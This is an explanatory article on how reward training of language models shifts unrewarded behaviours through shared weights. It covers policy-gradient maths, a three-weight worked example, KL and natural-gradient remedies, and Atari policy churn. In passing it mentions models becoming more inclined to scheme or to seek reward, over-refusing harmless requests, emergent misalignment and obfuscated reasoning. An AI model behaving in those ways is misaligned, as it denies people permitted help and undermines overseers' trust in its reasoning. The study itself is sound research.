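# Hitchhiking of unrewarded behaviours through shared parameters in gradient training

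## How reward changes a language model, and why ignored behaviour might average out

Hitchhiking is a side effect of training a neural network with rewards. Training that strengthens one behaviour because it scores well also changes another behaviour that had no influence on the score, because the network uses some of the same internal numbers to produce both. Population geneticists use the word similarly, for a neutral gene variant that spreads because it sits beside a favoured one on the chromosome.

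The effect matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers reward these models for fairly narrow achievements, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that passes its tests, and then use them for nearly everything. Training a model heavily on maths could also make it more honest, ruder or more inclined to scheme, but there is a reasonable argument that it should not do so systematically. The argument rests on elementary probability and is correct within its limits.

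### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

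Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input.

A disposition, such as honesty or rudeness, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A model's rudeness is the probability that it answers rudely, averaged over all the prompts that leave room for a rude answer. No single weight stores a disposition, but training can change one only by changing weights.

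Developers start from a model that has learned to predict text and train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Each update makes the tokens of an example more probable, which also reinforces its tone and any bad habits it contains. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or a simple program that checks the final result. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward is usually given once, for the complete answer, so it doesn't show which sentences were responsible for the score.

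### The update in symbols

The aim of reinforcement learning is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and with that substitution Lambert derives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ has one entry per weight and gives the direction of weight change that raises the probability of answer $y$ fastest. Each training step samples an answer, scores it, and moves the weights along that direction by an amount proportional to the score.

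Raw rewards make a poor multiplier. If a good answer earns 10 and a bad one 9, the recipe pushes both up almost equally hard, and only over many samples does the difference show. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b(x)$, typically the average reward for that prompt. What remains is the advantage, $A=R-b(x)$, which measures how much better an output scored than the average for its prompt. One step of training on one sample becomes

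$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The algorithms differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard, trains a second network of about the same size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and scores them against each other. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

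$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. The method is still in use, often with a reward of 1 for an answer that an automatic verifier accepts and 0 for any other. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula with this reward.

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that question do not change the model. GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it, so a cheerful greeting at the top of a correct solution gets the same +1.73 as the decisive line of algebra.

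Two other parts of GRPO limit how far the model moves. Clipping removes the incentive to shift a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning models don't use the penalty. Even when it is used, training computes it on answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the model responds to other kinds of prompts.

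### Why the pushes should cancel

That greeting looks like a problem. It had nothing to do with the algebra, and training has just made it more likely. The reassurance comes from an identity that takes two lines to prove. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, whatever the weights are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

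$$=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

If every answer earned the same score, the pushes would cancel on average, and the policy would not tend to change in any particular direction.

The identity is widely used in the field. It explains why subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ leaves the average update unchanged, since the baseline's average contribution is $b(x)$ times zero. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* adds the condition that the baseline must not depend on the sampled action. GRPO departs slightly from this condition because an answer's own reward enters the group mean. Lambert shows that, without the division by the standard deviation, this only rescales the update by a constant. In tasks with several steps, OpenAI's *Extra Material* applies the identity to rewards that came before an action. The action cannot have influenced those rewards, so they contribute zero to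 its update on average.

A behaviour that the scorer ignores is in much the same position. Suppose the model opens some of its maths answers with a greeting and the checker looks only at the final number. Split the answer into the opening $z$ (greeting or no greeting) and the solution $w$ that follows. The logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum, and the update splits accordingly:

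$$A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x,z)$$

If the advantage is independent of the opening, the average of the first term factorizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=0$$

This term is the direct effect, the change in a behaviour caused by the reward its own samples received, and it is zero on average. The common description, "pushed up as often as down", is accurate when good and bad scores are equally common. In the group of eight, the greeting appears with a wrong answer three times as often as with a correct one, but each downward push is a third as strong as each upward push, so they still cancel on average.

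The argument requires only that the behaviour be independent of reward within each prompt. The behaviour can be common or serious, so the argument applies to lying as well as to greetings, and it applies to models of any size. It also holds if the model greets people more on easy questions, where it scores better, because the advantage compares answers to the same prompt and differences between prompts drop out. If the behaviour is independent of reward at every step, the expected effect on it is still zero after ten thousand steps. A developer could then predict what a reinforcement learning run would do to a model by studying only what correlates with reward in the samples. A maths run, for example, would teach maths and any habits that help with maths, but leave the model's honesty and manners unchanged.

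Some practical experience fits this picture. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as fairly surgical, citing Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers ran reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone without losing its abilities on a broad set of other tasks. But a model could keep all of its abilities and still become noticeably more or less candid, which test scores might not show.

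### The step the argument leaves out

The cancellation covers only the first term of the split update. The second term, $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x,z)$, does not average to zero, and it is what makes the model better at maths. It does this by changing weights that the model also uses to compute the probability of a greeting. Training on algebra therefore makes the greeting slightly more or less likely too, even though the greeting had no effect on reward. Hitchhiking is this kind of change, in which a behaviour that reward did not select shifts because it shares weights with one that reward did select.

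The averaging-out argument would be complete if the policy were a lookup table, with a separately adjustable entry for every choice in every situation. Raising the entry for a good solution would then leave the entry for the greeting unchanged. No language model can work like that, because there are vastly more possible texts than weights, and nobody would want one that did, because it couldn't apply what it learned to new texts. A model that learns to carry digits on one sum can carry them on sums it has never seen because it uses the same weights for both. Hitchhiking is this same generalization affecting a behaviour that nobody intended to change.

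The effect may still be small. Its strength depends on the gradient overlap of the two behaviours, which is the inner product of the parameter gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. If this overlap is close to zero for most pairs of unrelated behaviours, or positive for one rewarded answer and negative for the next, the averaging-out argument will be nearly right in practice even though it skips a step. Finding out whether either condition holds requires measurements on real networks, not just algebra.

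### Which behaviour can hitchhike

Calling behaviour "unrewarded" when training did reward it causes a lot of confusion. Suppose the model begins to double-check its arithmetic during the maths run. The developers never asked for this, and the checker grades only the final number. But answers that include a check are right more often, so double-checking comes with a positive advantage in the samples, and training selects it directly. Long answers under a learned reward model can be a similar case; Lambert lists length bias among the known problems with training on human preferences. Such changes may surprise the people running the training, but they are still direct effects of the reward.

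The greeting occurs in the training samples, where it collects positive and negative advantages that cancel. The model's response to a request for help covering up a theft never occurs in training, because no maths prompt is about that. Training therefore has no direct effect on this response, since there is nothing to average. The response is also harder to monitor than the greeting, because a developer could read every transcript of the run without seeing it.

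Hitchhiking can change the greeting and the response about the theft. The growth in double-checking is not hitchhiking to the extent that reward produced it. The distinction depends on whether the behaviour correlated with the advantage in the actual samples, regardless of what the designers intended. An experimenter who reports a side effect without checking that correlation has not ruled out the most obvious alternative, which is that reward reinforced the behaviour directly.

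Random drift is a separate effect. With a finite number of samples, the upward and downward pushes on a behaviour never cancel exactly, and the remainder makes the behaviour drift in no preferred direction, even if it shares no weights with anything rewarded.

### The dispute over what reward reinforces

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected to the common assumption that a system trained on reward will end up having reward as its goal. Turner argued that reward updates the network by reinforcing the computations that led to it. For example, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the can, the updates strengthen whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. They don't strengthen thoughts about the button, because those thoughts played no part in the robot's behaviour.

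The first version of the essay made a stronger claim, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew that wording as not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction was needed because the gradient in the formula above points towards whatever change in the weights makes the sampled answer more probable, and that change may not strengthen the process that produced the answer. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that do not plan with a model of the world.

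Turner comes closer to describing hitchhiking in a footnote than in the main text of the essay. Turner suggests there that updates most easily build on concepts the network already has. For example, an animal that already flees from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may start to flee from large furry animals in general, although most of them had nothing to do with the fright.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything but doubted the rest of Turner's argument. Gradient descent usually finds policies that collect a lot of reward, he argued, and once a system understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to beat "do the task". He considered a policy's higher score a strong reason in itself to expect training to find it. He also said that if training could only strengthen what was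 already there, it would be hard to explain how GPT-3, an early large language model, got from word statistics to word meanings. Turner answered that Christiano's argument explained why an outcome ought to happen without tracing the causal chain that leads to it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms do produce reward-seekers, and cites the essayist Gwern as holding that a broad range of them do.

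Christiano's argument works well for behaviour that raises the score, but it is little help with behaviour that doesn't affect the score, because a better-scoring policy can be just as rude as a worse-scoring one. The most useful remark in the exchange on such behaviour is another participant's aside that plain policy-gradient training, without lookahead, cannot reinforce an action the system has never tried, except through generalization by function approximation. This means using one set of weights for many situations instead of a table. The participant treated this as a minor exception, but it is the only way that training on maths could change how a model responds to a request about a theft.

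Another participant thought the restriction hardly mattered, because if some weight already governs how strongly a network aims at reward, the gradient will affect that weight whichever action the system sampled. Turner objected that this assumes the network already has such machinery, arranged so that a small change can strengthen it. Turner also argued that simpler habits learned earlier may leave little for the gradient to add. On either view, whether an untried behaviour changes depends on what the network contains before training and how much of it the rewarded answers use.

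## A worked example: a rewarded behaviour, an ignored one and a weight they share

A model with three weights is enough to show hitchhiking. The model gets one prompt and chooses whether to do behaviour A and whether to do behaviour B. A might be using a sound method on a sum, and B might be opening the answer with a greeting. The reward is 1 if the model does A and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of B.

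It is easiest to follow the two behaviours through their log-odds. A behaviour with probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 0 corresponds to 50%, −3 to 4.7% and 4 to 98.2%. Each behaviour has a list of three numbers, $\varphi$, for how much each weight counts towards it:

$$\varphi_A=(1,0,1),\qquad \varphi_B=(0,1,1)$$

The log-odds $\theta\cdot\varphi$ are $\theta_1+\theta_3$ for A and $\theta_2+\theta_3$ for B, so the two behaviours share only the third weight. Training starts from $\theta=(0,-3,0)$, where the model does A half the time and B about once in 21 answers. The model chooses A and B independently, so answers with A are no more likely to contain B than answers without A.

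### One update, sample by sample

The average reward at the start is 0.5, so an answer with A has an advantage of +0.5 and an answer without it −0.5. The gradient of a choice's log-probability is $(1-p)\varphi$ when the behaviour occurs and $-p\varphi$ when it does not. Multiplying by the advantage gives the push that each kind of sample exerts along $\varphi_A$ and along $\varphi_B$:

| Sample | Probability | Advantage | Push along $\varphi_A$ | Push along $\varphi_B$ |
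|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.4% | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.476 |
| A without B | 47.6% | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.024 |
| B without A | 2.4% | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.476 |
| neither | 47.6% | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.024 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is B's direct effect, which is zero as expected. The pushes along $\varphi_A$ do not cancel. Even the samples without A contribute +0.25, because their negative advantage makes leaving A out less likely.

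The average update is therefore $0.25\,\alpha\,(1,0,1)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. It leaves B's private weight at −3 but raises the third weight, which A and B share, so B's log-odds rise half as much as A's.

The same holds at every later step, since B stays independent of the reward. By the time A's log-odds reach 4, the weights are $(2,-3,2)$ and B's log-odds have risen from −3 to −1. The model now does A in 98.2% of its answers and B in 26.9%, up from 4.7%, even though the run never rewarded greetings on average.

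Most of this happens early. With a step size of 0.1, the run takes about 310 steps. A's log-odds are halfway to 4 after about 56 steps, when B has reached 11.9%. The updates along $\varphi_A$ shrink as A becomes nearly certain, so B also changes more slowly.

### Changing the sign

B rose because the inner product $\varphi_A\cdot\varphi_B$ was positive. Changing how B uses the third weight changes the outcome, with the same start, reward and training:

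| $\varphi_B$ | $\varphi_A\cdot\varphi_B$ | B's log-odds at the end | B's probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 26.9% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| (0, 1, −1) | −1 | −5 | 0.7% |

The gradient overlap of doing A and doing B is this inner product multiplied by $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, so the two have the same sign. At the start of the original example, the overlap is 0.476. Negative overlap can also harm abilities that developers want to keep. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) uses the term negative interference when learning to solve one problem lowers the probability of correct solutions to others.

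Log-odds shift equally in the first and last rows, but probability changes by 22 percentage points in one and 4 in the other. If a behaviour is very rare, even a large shift in its log-odds can go unnoticed. If B's log-odds had started at −10, or about one answer in 22,000, the same run would have brought it to about one in 3,000. A test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss B both before and after the run.

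### What a penalty on B does

A developer who dislikes B could subtract a cost $c$ from the reward whenever it occurs. B is then no longer independent of the advantage, and it has a direct effect of its own, a downward one. At each step B's log-odds change in proportion to

$$p_A(1-p_A)\,(\varphi_A\cdot\varphi_B)\;-\;c\,p_B(1-p_B)\,(\varphi_B\cdot\varphi_B)$$

At the start this is $0.25-0.090\,c$, which is positive unless $c$ exceeds about 2.8. To stop B from rising at first, the developer would have to set the penalty for B at nearly three times the reward for A. The penalty has to be this large because the model seldom does B, so training seldom punishes it, while A pulls on the shared weight in every sample. If B had started at 50%, any penalty above 0.5 would have been enough.

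With a smaller penalty, B's probability rises and then falls. For $c=1$ it climbs from 4.7% to a peak of about 6.9% when A's probability is about 85%. It is back at its starting value when A reaches about 95%, and it keeps falling after that. As A saturates, its pull on the shared weight weakens, and the penalty on B outweighs it. Someone who measured B only in the first part of the run would conclude that the penalty had failed.

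The correction depends on B coming up in training. The training prompts may never give the model an occasion for B. For example, a model trained only on maths problems is never asked to help cover up a theft. In that case the second term is missing, however large $c$ is, and B ends at 26.9% in other situations where it can come up.

### The general formula

The three-weight model is a special case of a formula that holds approximately for any network. Take any output $y'$ to any prompt $x'$, whether or not training ever uses either. For a small change in the weights, the change in $\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$ is about the inner product of its gradient with that weight change. Putting in the policy-gradient update gives

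$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\alpha\sum_i A_i\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x'),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big\rangle$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of sample $i$. Each training sample moves the unrelated output by the step size times its advantage times the gradient overlap. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives this relation for GRPO token by token, leaving out the clipping. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction in a theorem about models that learn from each other's rewards: a successful answer that a model did not sample itself contributes no direct term to its gradient, but the theorem expressly leaves open indirect effects through shared parameters.

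The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so if $y'$ overlaps equally with every answer in the group, the contributions cancel, however large the overlap is. The net effect on $y'$ depends on whether it overlaps more with the better answers than with the worse ones. This matters because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers to the same hard question are highly similar. Two behaviours can therefore share much of the network even when training on one barely changes the other.

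Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* that overlap is symmetric, so raising the likelihood of one example affects a second as much as raising the second affects the first. But the side effects of two training runs need not be symmetric, because they also depend on how often the model produces the rewarded behaviour. In the example, the model does B so rarely that rewarding B and ignoring A would at first move A's log-odds less than a fifth as fast as rewarding A moves B's.

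### Three factors of one update

A model's output comes from raw scores, called logits, which a final step turns into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this to split the influence of one training example on another prediction into three factors. In the supervised case, for a training example $(x_u,y_u)$ and another prompt $x_o$ that somebody is watching, the formula is

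$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)=-\alpha\;\mathcal N(x_o)\;\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal G(x_u,y_u)+O(\alpha^2)$$

(They write $\mathcal A$ for the factor $\mathcal N$.)

The gap $\mathcal G$ is the model's current prediction minus the answer in the training example. It drives the update and shrinks as the model learns the example. The similarity $\mathcal K$ is the product of the logits' gradients for the two prompts and determines how much of the update carries over from one to the other. The normalization $\mathcal N$ depends only on the watched prediction. It accounts for probabilities having to add up to one, so that raising all the logits equally leaves the prediction unchanged.

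For a sample in which the model does A, the gap in the example has size $1-p_A$, the similarity is $\varphi_A\cdot\varphi_B$, and the normalization for doing B is $1-p_B$. At the start, their product is $0.5\times1\times0.953$, which is the overlap of 0.476 given earlier. In reinforcement learning, the advantage multiplies this product and can reverse its sign.

Ren demonstrates the factors on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After one deliberately large update on an image of a 4, the network also gave the label "4" a higher probability when it saw a 9, but hardly changed its prediction for a 0. The network's gradients for a 4 are more similar to those for a 9 than to those for a 0, just as a 4 looks more like a 9 to people. The effect accumulated with repeated training and faded as the network approached convergence. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that a similar effect explains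 one kind of fabrication in fine-tuned language models, in which a model answers one question with phrases from the answer to another.

A language model's last layer can make similarity between contexts hard to avoid. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the decomposition to reinforcement learning and separates the part of $\mathcal K$ that comes from this layer, which turns a vector of internal features into a score for each token. This part is the inner product of the feature vectors for the two contexts. If it is never negative, reinforcing a token in one context favours the same token in every other. In two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, feature vectors for different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The rest of the network contributes the remaining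 part of $\mathcal K$, which can distinguish between contexts much more finely, so these figures do not show that rewarding a word makes it more common everywhere.

### Where the first-order picture fails

The formula treats the log-probability as linear in the weights, which is accurate for small steps. With a step size of 0.1, it predicts that one average update in the example raises B from 4.74% to 4.86%, which matches the exact figure to two decimals. For a single step of size 8, which raises A's log-odds to 4, it predicts 31.9% for B, but the true value is 26.9%. For a step of size 16, it predicts 214%, but the true value is 73%.

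Tomihari considers the error negligible in practice, because developers use small learning rates and limit the size of the gradient. This argument applies to a single step, but small errors can add up over thousands of steps. Ren restricts the claim that the first-order term dominates to one step or a short horizon.

Ren's analysis leaves out the effect of adaptive optimizers. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. If A depends three times as strongly on its private weight, $\varphi_A=(3,0,1)$, and everything else stays the same, plain gradient steps move the private weight three times as far as the shared one. When A's log-odds reach 4, B's probability is only 6.9%. An optimizer that evens out the two steps moves both weights equally far, and B ends at 11.9%. The side effect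 on B's log-odds is two and a half times as large for the same progress on A. The side effect still depends on overlap, but each weight's contribution to the overlap is scaled by its step size, so measuring overlap with the ordinary inner product can mislead.

The overlap can also change during training. $\mathcal K$ is constant in the example by construction, but in a real network the features change as it trains. Tomihari notes that theory guarantees a constant kernel only in the limit of infinite width. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work assumed that fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation but did not measure how close.

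Ren makes a weaker assumption, that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable. Under this assumption, if training on a 4 affects 9s more than 0s now, it will still do so later. In the digit network, the size of the similarities changed a lot after the first 30 or so passes through the data, but their ranking mostly held. A stable ranking is enough to predict which behaviours will change most, but not how much they will have changed after a long run.

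### Separate weights

The simplest remedy is for A and B to share no weights. With $\varphi_A=(1,0,0)$ and $\varphi_B=(0,1,0)$ the overlap is zero, and B stays at 4.7% however long training rewards A. The drawback is that, as with a lookup table, training on one behaviour no longer generalizes to the other.

Even partial separation can help. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that refuse harmless requests because they sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals as the example answers. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests but also rejected over 20% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. The two kinds of request had very similar gradients,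 and fine-tuning did not change that.

Lu and colleagues then added an earlier training stage that pushes the internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. The models refused harmless requests less often and kept most of their resistance to harmful ones. This intervention is better evidence for the mechanism than the similarity alone. But one of the five benchmarks had also supplied the harmless prompts for the separating stage, so the other four are a fairer test. All the training was supervised fine-tuning, with no reward or advantage.

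An unrewarded preference can grow even if the model has a separate set of weights for every context. Suppose two tokens are equally correct at the same point in an answer and the model prefers one of them. It samples that one more often, so training reinforces it more often, which can strengthen the preference. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) derive this for plain policy-gradient training in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. This growth is not hitchhiking, because the two tokens compete for the same probability and the choice between them is therefore not an independent behaviour like B.

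Li and colleagues got a different result with shared weights. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial sequences and rewarded them only for the class of the token they chose. Before this training, the preferred token within a class depended on the preceding sequence. Without a KL penalty, the models first sharpened these preferences and then came to favour one token of a class almost regardless of the sequence. This collapse occurred in all 48 runs of the main setting. Training with the exact average gradient had the same result, so sampling noise was not the cause. Training only the last layer did not produce the collapse within 5,000 steps, which suggests that the shared internal representation is responsible. Plain gradient descent also produced it, but more slowly than AdamW.

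### The natural policy gradient

A developer can also keep the shared weight and choose a different direction for the update. Ordinary gradient training looks for the greatest gain in reward for a given distance moved in the weights. The natural policy gradient, which Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, introduced, measures distance by how much the policy's output probabilities change. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix

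$$F=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta)^{\top}\big]$$

in which the average runs over the situations that the policy encounters and the actions it takes there.

In the example, $F=p_A(1-p_A)\,\varphi_A\varphi_A^{\top}+p_B(1-p_B)\,\varphi_B\varphi_B^{\top}$. With three weights and only two behaviours this matrix has no inverse, so the natural choice is the shortest update that satisfies the equation. Its direction is

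$$\left(\tfrac23,\,-\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13\right)$$

Its inner product is 1 with $\varphi_A$ and 0 with $\varphi_B$, so A rises and B does not change. The shared weight still goes up, but B's private weight goes down by the same amount, which cancels the effect on B. When A's log-odds reach 4, the weights are about $(2.67,-4.33,1.33)$ and B's probability is still 4.7%.

The natural gradient protects B only if the choice about B comes up in training. If it never does, the second term of $F$ is missing, and the shortest solution is $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$. This is the ordinary gradient direction, so B goes to 26.9% as before. Protecting B can also change other behaviours. If a behaviour C never comes up in training and depends only on the second weight, ordinary training doesn't change it, but the natural gradient lowers its log-odds by 1.33 because it uses that weight to keep B from changing.

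In practice, the protection also weakens when B is rare. Kakade added a small constant, about 0.001, to the diagonal of $F$ at every step to keep the matrix invertible. This makes B's log-odds move slightly, about 0.7% as far as A's at the starting values, compared with 50% under ordinary training. But if B occurred once in 100,000 answers, they would move about 49% as far, and the protection would almost disappear.

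### A KL penalty on the training prompts

The KL penalty has the same limitation. Suppose it has weight $\beta$ and uses the starting policy as its reference model. Li and colleagues use the known result that the best policy under such a penalty is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{q/\beta}$, where $q$ is the output's expected reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal expected rewards therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

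With $\beta=0.25$ in the original example, the best policy has log-odds of $1/0.25=4$ for A and −3 for B, so it does A in 98.2% of answers and B in 4.7%, which is B's starting rate. During training, B first climbs to about 10% and then falls back, because the penalty has no effect until the probabilities have moved and is weak for a rare behaviour. A run that stops early can therefore end with a side effect that a longer run would have removed.

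If B never comes up in training, the penalty covers only A. Training still stops when A's log-odds reach 4, but the weights have moved along $(1,0,1)$ throughout and B ends at 26.9%, the same as without any penalty. Measuring the divergence on the training prompts would not reveal this change in B, because the divergence is the same whether or not B uses the third weight.

A stronger penalty reduces the side effect by reducing the learning. With $\beta=0.5$, A stops at 88%, and a B that is never trained directly stops at 11.9%. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in supervised fine-tuning that spread an unintended tendency to give malicious answers. As the weight on the KL penalty rose from 0.5 to 5, the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 26% to 4%, and accuracy on the intended task fell from 99% to 88%. A penalty aimed at the monitored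 trait lowered the rate to about 6% without reducing accuracy, but it requires the developer to know which trait to monitor.

Computing the penalty on the training data is convenient because the program is already processing those prompts. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) does this to test a KL penalty against emergent misalignment, which is broad misconduct that appears after training on bad examples from one domain. The misconduct shows up on prompts unlike the training data, but the penalty can still help if the weights that preserve the model's original answers to the training prompts also preserve its answers to other prompts, which again depends on how much the weights behind the two sets of answers overlap.

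### How far the argument goes

The example proves that training can cause a large, consistent change in a behaviour that does not affect the reward, even with no sampling noise and no correlation between the behaviour and the score. Changes in unrewarded behaviour therefore need not average out. The example does not show that a change is likely in any particular case, since the values of $\varphi_B$ were chosen freely and different values made B rise, fall or stay the same. It also gives no reason to expect training on maths to increase rudeness rather than reduce it. For a real pair of behaviours, the sign and size of the overlap have to be measured.

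A similar effect occurs in language models. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that scoring only a model's final answers can also change the reasoning text before them, partly because the same weights produce both, so what the model learns about answers carries over to its reasoning.

Li and colleagues repeated their experiment on two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, again rewarding only the class of the chosen token. Without a KL penalty, the preferences within a class grew ten to twenty times stronger, which is the pattern Li and colleagues derive for separate weights. In the small transformers, those preferences had collapsed. With the penalty, they returned to their original strength in both kinds of model. Li and colleagues could not explain why the two kinds of model moved in opposite directions without the penalty, and they have not measured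 how large either effect is in training on natural tasks.

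## How much of the rest one update disturbs: Atari agents and language models

The worked example follows one unrewarded behaviour, but a real network responds to more situations than anyone could list. Researchers can sample some of them and count how many responses change after training. Two such measurements gave almost opposite results. In agents that learn Atari games, one update changes the preferred action in about a tenth of all situations. In a large language model, a whole reinforcement learning run leaves the output probabilities nearly unchanged at most points in a text.

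### Policy churn in Atari agents

In a deep Q-network, or DQN, the network estimates how much future score each possible action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each update fits these estimates to a small batch of remembered moments of play. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much an update changes the policy in a situation $s$ by the probability it moves between actions:

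$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big|$$

If the policy always takes the top-rated action, $W$ is 1 when that action changes and 0 when it doesn't, so the average of $W$ over many situations is the fraction in which the action changes. Schaul and colleagues call these rapid changes "policy churn".

The experiments used two quite different agents on 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, had 1.7 million weights and learned from batches of 32 moments of play. A version of R2D2, an agent with a memory, had 5.5 million weights and used batches of 2,560. On average, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. These situations came from the agent's store of past play. A batch of 32 is a negligible part of that store, so nearly all of DoubleDQN's changes happened in situations that were not in the batch.

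Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured value is about one.

Most of the churn probably doesn't improve the policy. Changing the first policy directly into the final one would take at most one flip per situation, while a DQN run of ten million updates makes about a million flips per situation. In Pong, each update still caused flips in about 5% of situations late in training, when the agent's score had stopped changing. Many policies earn the same score, for example because some moves have no effect while a character is falling, so an agent can keep switching between these policies without changing its score.

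Several experiments narrowed down the causes:

- Giving the agents extra actions that duplicated others barely changed the churn, and most flips were not between equivalent actions.
- Churn stayed high when the agent learned from a fixed distribution of data, and also when it learned from the scores it had actually obtained instead of from its own shifting estimates.
- A training method that widens the gap between the best action's estimate and the others reduced churn substantially.
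- Churn fell sharply when only a linear function of fixed features remained trainable.

Schaul and colleagues concluded that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a deep network, in which any update can affect behaviour in every situation. Churn is not a pure case of hitchhiking, because the shared weights also spread sampling noise, and the flipped actions belong to the game the agent is learning. The measurement shows how widely an update changes the agent's actions, but not whether repeated updates push a behaviour in the same direction.

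### Penalizing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, measured churn on a reference batch that shares no data with the training batch. They found that, to first order, churn depends on the gradient overlap between the two batches. They also described how churn can compound in the many agents that train one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. An unintended change in the values misdirects the next policy update, and an unintended change in the policy alters the values that the value network has to learn.

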